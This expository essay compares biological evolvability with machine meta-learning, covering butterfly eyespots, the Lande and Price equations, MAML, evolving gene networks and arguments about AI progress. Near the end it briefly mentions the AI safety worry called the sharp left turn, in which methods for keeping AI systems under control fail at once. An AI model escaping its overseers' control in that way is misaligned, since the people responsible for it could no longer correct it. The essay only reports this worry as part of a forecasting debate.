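# Where the analogy between biological evolvability and machine meta-learning breaks down

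## Evolvability, meta-learning and two ways to compare them

Evolvability is the capacity of a population or lineage to generate heritable variation that turns out to be adaptive. Meta-learning trains a machine learning system to learn new tasks better or faster. Both involve two processes running at different speeds. The faster process adapts to particular circumstances, as when a population adjusts to a new climate or a neural network to a new set of images. The slower process changes how well the faster one adapts. Computer scientists call the faster process the inner loop and the slower one the outer loop.

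Some theorists have tried to formalise the resemblance. *How evolution learns to generalise*, for instance, links the evolution of evolvability to generalisation, which is a trained system's success on new cases. Forecasters of AI progress also appeal to evolution, but draw opposite conclusions from it. How much one can infer from the resemblance depends on which biological process one compares with which computational one, and there are two quite different ways to pair them.

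### Evolvability and the genotype-phenotype map

Natural selection can only keep or discard variants that already exist, so adaptation needs a supply of variants that are at least occasionally useful. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, illustrated this requirement with a failed computing experiment. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve working computer programs by mutating their code and selecting the better ones, but the mutations in effect randomised what the programs did, and the programs did not adapt. By 1992 Koza had evolved programs that performed well on complex tasks, by representing each program as a tree and recombining whole branches. Both systems used random change and selection, but they represented programs differently, so random changes had different effects on the programs' behaviour.

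The biological counterpart of that representation is the genotype-phenotype map, the rule, carried out by development, that turns genetic differences into differences in traits. Wagner and Altenberg argued that this map is under genetic control and can therefore evolve. They also distinguished variation from variability, terms that biologists often use interchangeably. Variation means the differences present among individuals, which researchers can measure directly. Variability is the propensity to vary. It resembles solubility, which describes what salt would do in water rather than its current state. Evolvability in their sense depends on variability.

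Not everyone defines evolvability that way. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* compares several definitions. Kirschner and Gerhart include any capacity to generate heritable trait variation, whatever its effect on fitness, while Houle ties evolvability to a population's current variation. Part of the disagreement is about timescale. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025) explain in their review *Evolvability* that over a few generations, evolvability depends mostly on the genetic variance already in the population. Over tens to hundreds of generations, mutation, selection, migration and chance change that variance. Over longer periods, development itself evolves, which changes the kind of variation a lineage can produce.

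Modularity, an organisation in which a change to one part has few effects on the others, may matter a great deal in the map. Wagner and Altenberg's example is a fruit fly gene called *eyeless*. Halder and colleagues switched it on in the wrong tissues in 1995, and the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae, complete with cornea, pigment and light-sensitive cells. A single signal had changed the position of the whole eye relative to the rest of the body but left the relations among its parts intact. Modularity is expected to let selection improve one function without spoiling another. This kind of evolvability depends on mutations having confined effects, which modularity of function does not guarantee. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* points out that organs are distinct functional units, yet different parts of the genome do not encode different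 organs.

Developmental bias is the tendency of development to produce some trait variants more readily than others. Because of this bias, traits do not vary at random, even if mutations in DNA are more or less random.

### Butterfly eyespots

The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* shows modularity and developmental bias on the same wing. It has a row of eyespots along the wing margin, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. Cells at the centre of each spot emit a chemical signal whose strength largely determines the spot's size. The surrounding tissue turns black or gold depending on how strong a signal it receives, so its response thresholds determine the proportion of black to gold.

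Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, bred these butterflies for ten generations. They selected two eyespots to change in the same direction in some lines, such as both larger or both more golden, and in opposite directions in others. Size responded either way. Lines bred for two large or two small spots moved about 4 to 6 standard deviations from unselected controls, and lines bred for one large and one small spot soon produced combinations absent from the starting population. Colour responded only when both spots were selected in the same direction, by about 2 to 3 standard deviations. Selection for one blacker and one more golden spot produced no new combinations. Relative to the selection applied, colour changed at rates of 0.095 to 0.191 when the spots were selected in the same direction and at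 no more than 0.038 when they were selected in opposite directions.

Allen and colleagues attribute the contrast to development. Size is modular across eyespots because each eyespot has its own signalling centre, which genes can adjust separately. The thresholds that determine colour seem to be common to a large area of the wing, so colour is not modular.

### The response to selection

Quantitative genetics, the branch of biology that deals with continuously varying traits, has a compact way to express such biases. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, takes as the starting point the Lande equation, which holds under certain simplifying conditions:

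Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in the population's mean traits over one generation. The vector β is the selection gradient, which measures how strongly relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay fixed. G is the matrix of heritable (strictly, additive genetic) variation, with each trait's heritable variance on the diagonal and the heritable covariances between traits off the diagonal.

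Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If selection favours an equal increase in both, β = (1, 1), and each trait changes by 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If selection instead favours an increase in the first and an equal decrease in the second, β = (1, −1). The first trait then changes by 1 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 and the second by 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −0.2. The population moves one ninth as far as in the first case, although selection is equally strong.

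Watanabe gives the standard measure of evolvability in a chosen direction as the response along that direction divided by the strength of selection. In the example, it is 1.8 for changing both traits in the same direction and 0.2 for changing them in opposite directions. Its average over all directions is 1, the same as for two uncorrelated traits with the same variances, so the covariance has not made the population less evolvable overall. Inherited bias speeds change in some directions and slows it in others, and whether it helps depends on which directions selection favours.

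Selection on a single trait also changes traits genetically correlated with it. With β = (1, 0), selection favours only the first trait, but the second rises by 0.8 as the first rises by 1. If other selection holds the second trait in place, the heritable variance still available to the first falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Biologists call this remaining variance conditional evolvability, and the drop measures how much a lack of modularity limits the first trait's ability to evolve.

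Measured values are much smaller when scaled to the size of the trait. Pélabon and colleagues report a median of 0.23% across 1,665 estimates for morphological traits. Under selection as strong as selection on fitness itself, a trait with this median value would change by about 0.23% a generation and take about 300 generations to double.

The butterflies also show the limits of the G matrix. The genetic correlation between the two eyespots was 0.68 for colour and 0.58 for size. Allen and colleagues reasoned that if such correlations alone decided the outcome, colour and size would respond in broadly similar ways. The team had chosen two traits known to develop differently, and the responses differed too. One explanation they offer is that much of the visible difference in colour between two spots on a wing came from accidents of development and was not heritable. The true correlation for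 colour may also have been much higher, since the estimate had a standard error of 0.15. In either case, G summarises the variation a population has now, while the genotype-phenotype map determines what variation it could come to have.

Researchers disagree about how long such biases last. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* describes the usual expectation that scarce variation slows evolution in a given direction without preventing it, so measurements on one population should predict little about the distant future. But in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, Rohner and Berger (2023) found that biases in the development of insect wings matched how species diverged over roughly 60 million years. The match doesn't necessarily mean that the bias constrained the species' evolution, since past selection may have shaped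 the bias as well.

A developmental bias can also disappear. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, measured 1,249 males from 288 species and other taxa in the wider group to which *Bicyclus* belongs. The colours of the two main forewing eyespots were closely correlated almost everywhere except in *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar, most of whose species have a much broader yellow ring on the rear eyespot. The team grafted signalling cells from the rear eyespot to positions further forward on the wings of 473 pupae. The same cells induced a narrow yellow ring at the front of the wing and a broad one once their signal crossed a particular vein. The signal had stayed the same, but the tissue had acquired different thresholds for responding to it in different regions. The genotype-phenotype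 map changed in this lineage, and eyespot colour has evolved faster since. This is a change in evolvability, but it doesn't show that natural selection favoured the new map because it made eyespots more evolvable.

### Meta-learning

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called its parameters, written θ. Training reduces a loss L, a number that measures how badly the network does at a task. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

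Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, used this machinery to look for parameters that are easy to train further. Their method, MAML, draws a batch of tasks from some family of tasks. For each task i, the inner loop starts from the shared parameters θ and takes one or a few training steps on a handful of examples:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

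where α is the size of the step. The algorithm then measures the loss of the adapted parameters θ′ᵢ on fresh examples from the same task. The outer loop changes θ so as to minimise the sum of those later losses:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

Since θ′ᵢ depends on θ through a gradient, the outer step has to differentiate through that gradient. Researchers normally keep some tasks out of this training and use them to test whether the system has become a better learner or has only learned the training tasks.

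MAML's outer objective does not include the loss before adaptation, so its best starting point can differ from the one ordinary training finds. Suppose a model has a single parameter and two tasks, with losses L₁ = θ²/2 and L₂ = (θ − 3)². Ordinary training on both tasks at once settles at θ = 2, where the losses add up to 3. At θ = 0 they add up to 9. After one inner step on each task with α = 0.5, a model that starts from 2 solves the second task exactly but still has a loss of 0.5 on the first, while a model that starts from 0 solves both. MAML's objective is therefore minimized at θ = 0, even though the loss there is higher before adaptation.

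An outer loop can search over more than starting parameters. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans and Witkowski, 2021) reviews other options: learning rates, the network's architecture (how its parts connect), auxiliary rewards, and the learning rule itself, which can be another neural network. An outer loop can also revise an agent harness, meaning the code, prompts and tools that make a language model act as an agent. In the example closest to biology, *Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding* (2024), the outer loop trains an artificial genotype-phenotype map, a model that grows a pattern from a short string of artificial DNA. The inner loop uses the map to build a collection of good and varied patterns. As training went on, inner loops started from a higher level and also improved faster.

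### The lineage mapping and the lifetime mapping

Frans and Witkowski propose a direct correspondence between meta-learning and evolvability. A population adapts by mutation and selection, and some genomes adapt faster than others because their mutations are more often useful. One can therefore measure a genome's evolvability by the expected fitness of its descendants after some number of generations, just as MAML evaluates parameters by their loss after some number of training steps. We can call this comparison the lineage mapping. Its inner loop is adaptation by mutation and selection, and its outer loop is change in evolvability.

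A simulation in the same paper illustrates the two loops. Each genome consists of two numbers, X and R. X is the genome's fitness. R sets how far its offspring's X can differ from its own, and has no effect on the genome's own fitness. R rose steadily when many genomes survived each generation, but showed no clear trend when only the fittest one survived. Both X and R changed over the same generations, under a rule that ranked genomes by X alone, without a separate outer loop.

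The other comparison, the lifetime mapping, treats an animal's learning as the inner loop and genetic evolution as the outer loop. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) simulates a version of this. The genome specifies a network's connection strengths at birth and how readily each connection changes with experience. During its life the network learns a task by trial and reward, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the genome to improve this learning. The experiment has three loops, because the network also tracks events within each trial, and the paper matches the usual "inner" and "outer" loops of meta-learning to the two fastest. Anyone using these labels has to say which two processes they mean, because the labels only describe relative position among nested processes.

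| | Lineage mapping | Lifetime mapping | MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adapts | A population | An individual animal | A network's parameters |
| Inner loop | Mutation and selection over generations | Learning within one life | Training steps on one task |
| Outer loop | Change in evolvability | Genetic evolution | Training of the starting parameters |
| What the outer loop alters | The genotype-phenotype map, mutation rates | Genes that shape the brain and its ways of learning | θ |
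| Fate of inner-loop results | Offspring inherit them as genes | Mostly lost at death, unless others learn them | Dropped before the next task, which starts again from θ |

Genetic evolution appears in both biological columns, as the inner loop in one and the outer loop in the other. Because the word "evolution" covers both roles, people often switch between them within an argument. For example, someone may observe that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains that learn a language in a few years, which is a case of a slow outer loop building a fast inner one. They may then add that evolution has also become better at evolving, so its improvements compound. Both claims might be true, but the first belongs to the lifetime mapping and the second to the lineage mapping. The first does not imply the second, because a species whose young learn quickly need not produce more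 useful mutations than any other.

Confusing the two mappings can also make biology and engineering seem more different than they are, for example by suggesting that only biology discards the results of its inner loop. In the lifetime mapping, an animal's knowledge does mostly die with it. In the lineage mapping, the results are changes in gene frequency, which the next generation inherits. Engineered systems can also discard their results, as MAML does with its adapted parameters after every task.

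### Four differences, and what counts as acceleration

Four differences could break the comparison. The most obvious is how long a cycle takes and how much it changes. Ten generations of butterfly breeding produce one modest shift in wing pattern, while a computer can run an inner loop of a few training steps many times over. The second difference is what the outer loop selects. MAML scores parameters by their performance after learning, but natural selection acts on organisms that survive and reproduce now, and biologists have long disputed whether it can favour a capacity that helps only later generations. The two cases may also differ in whether learned results pass to the next generation, though for biology the answer depends on which mapping is used. The fourth difference is the outer objective, the quantity by which the outer loop keeps or discards changes. Finn and colleagues wrote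 theirs down as a formula, whereas nobody wrote one for the butterflies of Madagascar.

These differences matter most for whether progress accelerates. Acceleration here means a rise over time in the proportional rate of improvement, which is the gain per unit of time divided by the level reached. A system that scores 100, then 110, then 121 is improving at a steady 10% a step, even though its second gain is larger than its first. A system that scores 100, then 110, then 132 is accelerating, because its rate rises from 10% to 20%. This definition needs a scale with a meaningful zero, since adding 1,000 to every score would change the percentages.

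Getting better at improving is not enough to meet this standard. In Frans and Witkowski's simulation, R kept rising and fitness gains grew from one generation to the next, along a curve they describe as quadratic. If fitness grows as the square of time t, its proportional growth rate is 2/t, which falls from 20% a generation at generation 10 to 2% at generation 100. The *Heteropsis* butterflies do not meet the definition either, for a different reason. Brattström and colleagues speak of acceleration, but they measured how fast a wing pattern changed, and a change in pattern is not necessarily an improvement.

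## The case that evolution and meta-learning are one kind of process

Some biologists and computer scientists argue that natural selection changes the connections in a network of genes by the same rules that a learning algorithm uses to change a neural network, so results about one can carry over to the other. Watson and Szathmáry make the general case in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Learning theory explains how a system that improves in small steps can acquire knowledge from past experience and use it to guide later behaviour. They proposed that it might also explain how evolvability evolves, how ecological communities become organised, and how separate organisms come to form new kinds of individual. The strongest version of the claim appears in the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), where researchers describing their own work write that evolution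 can improve at evolving "in exactly the same way that a neural network can learn" to solve problems better.

The claim concerns the lineage mapping, with slow change in the genotype-phenotype map as the outer loop.

### How a gene network stores past selection

Genes regulate one another, since the product of one gene can raise or lower the activity of another. The usual model describes an organism by two sets of numbers. The list G gives each gene's activity in the embryo. The matrix B gives the strength of each regulatory connection, positive where one gene raises another's activity and negative where it lowers it. Development starts from P(0) = G and runs for ten steps, each of which changes the trait values P:

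P(t+1) = P(t) + tanh(B P(t)) − 0.2 P(t)

The last term is decay, and the function tanh limits the connections' influence to the range −1 to 1. If every connection is zero, each trait depends only on its own gene, which biologists call a one-to-one map.

Suppose two traits start at 0.5 and −0.1. Without connections between their genes, the second stays negative throughout development. If a connection of strength 0.3 runs each way between the genes, the second trait after one step is 0.8 × (−0.1) + tanh(0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.07, so the first gene has made it positive. A mutation that made the first gene strongly negative could likewise lower the second trait, so the two traits tend to vary together.

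Selection can build such a connection without foresight. Strengthening the connection from gene 1 to trait 2 by a small amount δ changes trait 2 by roughly δ × P₁ in each step of development. That raises fitness if trait 1 is positive and the environment favours a higher trait 2, or if trait 1 is negative and the environment favours a lower one. Suppose the environment favours high values of both traits for a long period and then low values of both. Selection raises G in the first period and lowers it in the second, so G finally reflects only the latest environment. The connection gets stronger in both periods, so it comes to reflect that the two traits do well when they match, which was true throughout.

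Neuroscientists know this rule as Hebbian learning, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. It lets a network store more than one pattern. With four traits, suppose one environment favours (+, +, +, +) and another favours (+, +, −, −). The connections within the first pair of traits and within the last pair strengthen in both environments, while those between the pairs strengthen in one and weaken in the other. Mutations then tend to change traits in pairs, so the lineage can readily produce (−, −, +, +), which neither environment favoured, but will seldom produce (+, −, +, −). There must be some limit to how many patterns a network can store, and Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, investigated how the number of stored phenotypes scales with network size.

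### An evolving map on a rugged landscape

Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, tested whether a memory of past selection can help a population find better solutions or only return to old ones faster. They simulated evolution on rugged fitness landscapes. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every combination of traits, and a rugged one has many local peaks, which are combinations that no small change improves. A population that climbs by small beneficial steps gets stuck on the first peak it reaches.

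In these landscapes, fitness is a sum over pairs of traits. Some pairs contribute most when the two traits have the same sign, others when the signs are opposite. The team used two kinds of landscape. In the first, 100 traits were the pixels of a 10 × 10 black-and-white image of concentric squares, and fitness depended on whether neighbouring pixels matched or differed as they do in that image. Only the image and its negative satisfy every pair, which makes 2 combinations out of 2¹⁰⁰. Local peaks arise when one patch of pixels settles on the image and the next patch on its negative. Each patch is right internally, and repairing the boundary would mean changing many pixels at once. The second kind had 40 traits and random preferences for each pair, so that no combination could satisfy them all. (If A should match B and B should match C, but A should differ from C, one of the three must fail.)

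Each run consisted of many episodes, and each episode began with random values of G. On the image landscape, an episode lasted 5,000 generations. In each generation the program mutated one gene slightly and kept the mutation if fitness rose. The connections B stayed fixed until the end of the episode, when the program tried a tiny increase and a tiny decrease in each one and kept the changes that selection favoured. This step stood in for the combined effect of about 10,000 small mutations. The program then kept B but randomised G for the next episode, to represent a period in which some recurring stress, such as a toxin or a predator, is absent and the traits that deal with it drift. The image runs had 1,600 episodes, or 8 million generations. The random-preference runs reached the same total with 4,000 episodes of 2,000 generations. For comparison, the team ran the same process with a fixed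 one-to-one map.

Early episodes reached similar fitness with the fixed and evolving maps. Later episodes ended at higher and higher fitness with the evolving map, while the last episodes with the fixed map ended no higher than the first. The pattern held in all 30 repetitions on each kind of landscape. On the image landscape, evolution with the fixed map failed to find a best combination in 1,000 attempts from random starting points, while evolution with the final evolved map succeeded in all 1,000. The advantage was smaller with random preferences, where the evolved maps mostly made the best peaks easier to reach, and evolution with the fixed map sometimes reached those peaks too.

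Kounios and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The fitness formula rewards larger traits, and an evolving network has extra ways to produce them, so they scored only the sign of each trait. They also froze maps from different stages and let G evolve for 40,000 generations from new random values. Organisms with evolved maps started at about the same fitness as the others but improved faster and ended higher, so the map had changed how well they could evolve. Randomly generated networks did worse than the evolved one.

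The map improved through changes in its connections. After the first episode, they reflected the single peak the population had found. The second episode ended on a different peak, which reinforced the connections that suited both peaks and weakened the rest. In episodes 100 to 800, B closely resembled the table of preferences that defined the landscape. By the end, it also contained connections between distant pixels, which the landscape never rewarded directly but which agreed with the complete image.

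In these simulations, the map was tested on the same landscape that had shaped it. The starting points and the best phenotypes were new, but the rules that determined fitness were not. Meta-learning researchers usually set a stricter test, using tasks kept out of training. The final map on the image landscape was also very specialised. It had smoothed away the local peaks, so selection led to the same two images from almost anywhere, which would be a handicap if the environment came to favour a different image.

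### Evolvability as generalisation

Kounios and colleagues write that "evolvability is to evolution as generalization is to learning". A learner that only memorises its examples does well when they recur, and a population does something similar when genes that succeeded in the past become common. The evolutionary counterpart of generalisation is a tendency to produce new phenotypes that are fit even though selection has never acted on them.

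This comparison is meant to resolve a paradox. Selection cannot favour a way of developing because of benefits that have not yet arrived, so it seems unable to prepare a lineage for anything new. Learning systems also have no access to future cases, yet they often predict them well because past and future cases share some structure. In the simulations, selection kept a change in a connection only for its immediate effect on fitness. Evolvability improved as a by-product, because the high peaks had the same pairwise structure as the lower ones the population had already visited.

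The argument also explains why some kinds of variability are more useful than others. A higher mutation rate helps a population explore, but it is a single number, so it cannot store which traits go well together. The same is true of R, the quantity in Frans and Witkowski's simulation that set how far offspring could differ from their parents. A network of connections can store this information because it has a separate number for every pair of traits.

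Learning systems do not always generalise, and the comparison implies that evolution can fail to do so for the same reasons. The fitness landscape must have regularities, which it would lack if fitness were assigned at random to each whole combination of traits. The network must be able to represent those regularities, which a one-to-one map from genes to traits cannot do. Selection must visit many peaks, because a network shaped by too few may fit past environments so closely that it becomes less evolvable, as *How evolution learns to generalise* showed. The connections must also evolve more slowly than the traits. Kounios and colleagues justify this last assumption on the grounds that mutations can affect a gene's own activity at more sites than they can affect its link to any one other gene.

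Natural selection may not be necessary for this kind of learning. According to *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), some networks can store patterns, generalise and solve difficult problems without it, and selection may sometimes only preserve adaptations that this learning has already found. If so, evolution and machine learning may both have a network whose connections adjust slowly to the network's own behaviour, with selection as one of several ways to adjust them.

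### One equation for selection and learning

A more general argument starts from the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

where θ is a trait or parameter and w is relative fitness, scaled to average 1. Suppose half of a population has a trait value of 1 and half has a value of 3, with relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. The mean is 2. If offspring are identical to their parents, a quarter of the next generation has the value 1 and three quarters have the value 3, so the mean rises to 2.5. The covariance term accounts for this rise of 0.5. If every offspring also exceeds its parent by 0.1, the second term adds 0.1.

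Frank then splits the covariance into a variance multiplied by a slope. In the example the variance is 1 and relative fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of the trait, which again gives 0.5. With several traits and some random noise, the result is what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M determines how far a given force moves the system in each direction. The bias b is change that does not come directly from that slope, and ξ is noise. The Lande equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, has the form M f. So does a training step in MAML's inner loop, where f is the downhill slope of the loss and M is the step size α.

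| Term | A breeding population | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Average traits | The network's parameters |
| M | Variances and covariances of the traits | A fixed step size, or an estimate of the loss's curvature |
| f | Slope of relative fitness on each trait | Downhill slope of the loss |
| b | Changes between parent and offspring | Momentum from earlier steps |
| ξ | Chance differences in survival and reproduction | Random choice of training examples |

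Nested loops need only a small change. An individual inherits parameters θ, and learning during its life moves them to θ + Δθ. The outer loop measures performance at θ + Δθ but passes on θ. Frank puts both MAML and genetic evolution with lifetime learning in this class, because what the inner loop learns affects the score but is not passed on. Midler and Vazquez (2026) similarly treat evolution as optimising the initial condition from which a neural network learns.

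Frank illustrates the class with a simplified version of a 1987 model by Hinton and Nowlan. Each genotype is a string of 20 bits, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings, the target, has high fitness. A string with 19 correct bits is no fitter than one with 10, so selection cannot favour strings that are closer to the target. If each individual can try random changes to its string during its life, those that start closer to the target are more likely to reach it, so fitness rises gradually with closeness to the target. Offspring still inherit only the original string. This is the Baldwin effect, in which learning changes which genes selection favours without itself being inherited. Frank also treats the opposite case, in which groups or individuals pass on what they have learned, by applying the Price equation twice, once between groups and once within them.

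The law therefore covers both the lineage mapping and the lifetime mapping, whether or not a system inherits learned results. It covers so much because it is an identity. Frank writes that it is "not an empirical hypothesis". The Price equation holds both for a population that is adapting well and for one that is going extinct, since w stands for the reproduction that actually took place.

Because the two processes share an equation, some arguments about one also apply to the other. If M is close to zero in some direction, even a strong force produces little movement in that direction, whether because heritable variation is lacking or because an engineer chose a small step size. Allen and colleagues' butterflies, which hardly responded to selection for one blacker and one more golden eyespot, are an example, and so is a network with some of its parameters frozen.

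The Price equation doesn't determine the rates, because someone has to measure or choose M and f in each case. For example, Pélabon and colleagues' median of 0.23% per generation for morphological traits could not have been derived from the equation alone. The equation also takes M as given at each step, whereas evolvability and meta-learning are about how M, or the machinery behind it, changes over many steps. The simulations by Kounios and colleagues model that change, but they rely on assumptions that may be false for a given organism.

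The equation also leaves open what the outer loop selects for. In those simulations, selection on connections rewarded the fitness of the current phenotype, while MAML rewards a starting point for the performance it leads to after further training. Both fit the equation, with different quantities as w. The equation doesn't determine whether learned changes are inherited either, since Frank needs a separate version for each case.

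In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer gives conditions under which evolution and meta-learning match more closely. He assumes asexual organisms whose genotypes vary continuously and differ only slightly within the group being tracked, with mutations equally likely in every direction. From these assumptions he derives that the average genotype moves up the gradient of log-fitness with some added noise, and that the variance of the genotypes acts as the step size. Grimmer then imagines young birds that face a series of predators and run a fixed risk of death each time they fail to identify one. If the risk is 10%, a bird that fails three times has a 73% chance of surviving childhood, and one that fails eight times has a 43% chance. Log-fitness is then a sum over all the tasks, which is the objective of MAML++, a variant of MAML that scores performance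 throughout learning instead of only at the end.

The match depends on the birds' way of life. If they can reproduce after every task instead of once at the end of childhood, early failures matter more than late ones, and the objective becomes a weighted sum. Grimmer's derivation supports the idea that evolution can carry out meta-learning, but the objective evolution optimises depends on mortality and reproduction.

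### Larger genomes and larger networks

If natural selection is a learning algorithm, discoveries about learning should yield predictions about organisms. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, draws one from double descent, a pattern in how a model's errors on new cases change as it gains adjustable parameters. The errors first fall, then rise as the number of parameters approaches the number needed to fit the data exactly, then fall again in much larger models, often below their earlier minimum. The second fall was a surprise because statisticians had expected a model with too many parameters to memorise its data, noise included, and do badly on new cases.

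Frank reviews three explanations for why larger models can do better on unfamiliar cases. First, many settings of a very large model fit the data equally well, and the simple, smooth ones take up more of the space of possible settings, so training is more likely to find them. Second, a model with just enough parameters has to use all of them to fit the data, while a larger one can separate real patterns from noise. Third, extra parameters spread the remaining errors over many small mismatches, so an unfamiliar case is less likely to hit one large weakness.

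He then applies this to biology, treating regulatory connections as the parameters, the history of selection as the training data and new environments as the test. Organisms with larger regulatory systems should generalise better, so yeast should do better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. Double descent also occurs during training, so Frank expects recently evolved regulatory circuits to be more brittle than old ones. He suggests that the link between complexity and generalisation may have been a primary driver of the history of life.

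The article contains no new data, and its predictions would be hard to test cleanly. Yeast and bacteria differ in much besides regulation, including population size and reproduction rate. The prediction also depends on being well past the point where parameters and data balance, and it is unclear how to count either for a genome. Whether a genome is past that point matters because *How evolution learns to generalise* found that a cost on regulatory connections, which favours simpler networks, made simulated populations more evolvable. That finding is compatible with the prediction if such a cost mainly helps near the balance point and size helps beyond it. Frank argues that biology tends not to penalise complexity strongly, but that does not show which side of the point a real genome is on.

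Frank also uses "generalisation" in a different sense from Kounios and colleagues. One example is a nervous system that recognises snakes in general instead of only the rattlesnakes its ancestors met. An animal with such a system can cope with a new species of snake without any mutation. This ability is not evolvability, and an organism could have either without the other. Frank distinguishes the two and argues that they reinforce each other, since a lineage whose adaptations each cover a whole class of problems accumulates broad abilities instead of narrow fixes.

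### Whether the conditions hold in nature

A formal match does not by itself show which conditions real organisms meet. Grimmer makes a similar point about neural networks as models of the human mind, using a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A submarine moves underwater, as a fish does, but building submarines teaches us little about fish. Michael Desai also treats the connection between evolvability and the training of large models as unsettled, writing in *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) only that there "may be precise connections" between them.

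Proponents can reply that their case rests on more than shared form, because they have named conditions under which selection should improve evolvability, and biologists can look for them. Some of these conditions are plausible. Kounios and colleagues point out that interactions between traits are widespread in natural fitness landscapes, and that pairwise interactions, the simplest kind, are enough for their result. Populations also meet the same stresses repeatedly. Other assumptions are less secure. The simulation represents a whole population by a single genotype, and its selection rule keeps every beneficial mutation and rejects every harmful one. In real populations, chance often decides the fate of mutations with small effects, and a slight change in one regulatory connection may well have a small effect.

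The theory is better developed than the direct evidence from organisms. The review *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* cites several species of *Pheidole* ants that could still produce a caste of very large "supersoldiers" when researchers induced it in the laboratory. This suggests that the ants had kept the developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years without using it. That looks like a memory of past selection, although the programme may have survived because the ants use parts of it for something else. The match that Rohner and Berger found in insect wings could also reflect such a memory, but showing that would require evidence of what selection favoured before the bias arose.

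## Two opposed uses of the differences in forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress have drawn opposite conclusions from the differences between evolution and machine learning. Some argue that evolution was so different from an AI laboratory that its history is no guide to how fast AI will improve. Others argue that the differences favour the laboratory, so AI should improve faster than human ancestors did.

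Both groups argue mainly about one case. The human and chimpanzee lines split a few million years ago, and human brains are now about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. People began farming about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago, and have since landed on the Moon. Genetic evolution, a slow outer loop, had produced human learning, a fast inner loop whose results then grew far faster than anything before them. Some AI safety researchers expect AI training to lead to a similar leap, which they call the sharp left turn. The term also covers the separate fear that methods for keeping AI systems under control would fail at the same moment. This comparison between human evolution and AI training is the lifetime mapping, so the simulations of evolving gene networks, which concern the lineage mapping, are not evidence for or against it.

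### Engineers as the designers

One reason to discount evolution is that people do not build AI the way brains evolved. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, divides the analogy into three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about as broadly as a person. The first is that people will write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one. The second is that this search will do most of the design work, so the programmers will be unsure how the result works. The third is that the inner algorithm alone will be the AGI, just as a person can answer a question without waiting for natural selection to act. Byrnes expects AGI to fit at most two of these claims.

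Byrnes mainly argues against the idea that an automated search will design the learning algorithm. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aeroplane themselves. In the same way, Byrnes wrote, people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks this makes sense because automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits that description, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and it rests on a few general principles, so people can write it by hand. A million trials take about 17 minutes at a thousand runs a second, but about 38,000 years of machine time if each trial is a two-week training run.

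Byrnes does not treat meta-learning as a counterexample, even though its outer loop changes how a system learns, because the work he knew of adjusted some settings inside an algorithm that people had designed. He also considers GPT-3, a 2020 language model that in a sense learns from the text it is reading. It gained this ability through training, without people designing it. He sets this case aside because he doubts that such learning would be enough for AGI.

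Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning with a training run, and an adult with the trained system. In this comparison engineers take over the role of evolution, which weakens any forecast based on how long evolution took. But the comparison is no guide to how fast the engineers will be, since an algorithm that people design could still arrive suddenly.

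### Culture as the cause of the human leap

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. His essay, which won first prize in a contest run by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, begins with an ordinary animal species. The members of each generation learn throughout their lives, but everything they have learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction slightly change the mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning from the beginning.

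Humans go through the same cycle, except that before they die they pass some of what they know to the young through speech, imitation and, later, writing. The next generation gets better material to learn from and can add to it. On Pope's account, brains had long been improving steadily, but this made little difference while each brain's learning was lost at death. Once knowledge could accumulate, progress happened at the speed of learning rather than of genetic change.

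Pope supports this with a rough calculation. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second for a generation of 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution makes one update in that time, when the generation reproduces. If culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that still equals about 126,000 updates, so Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

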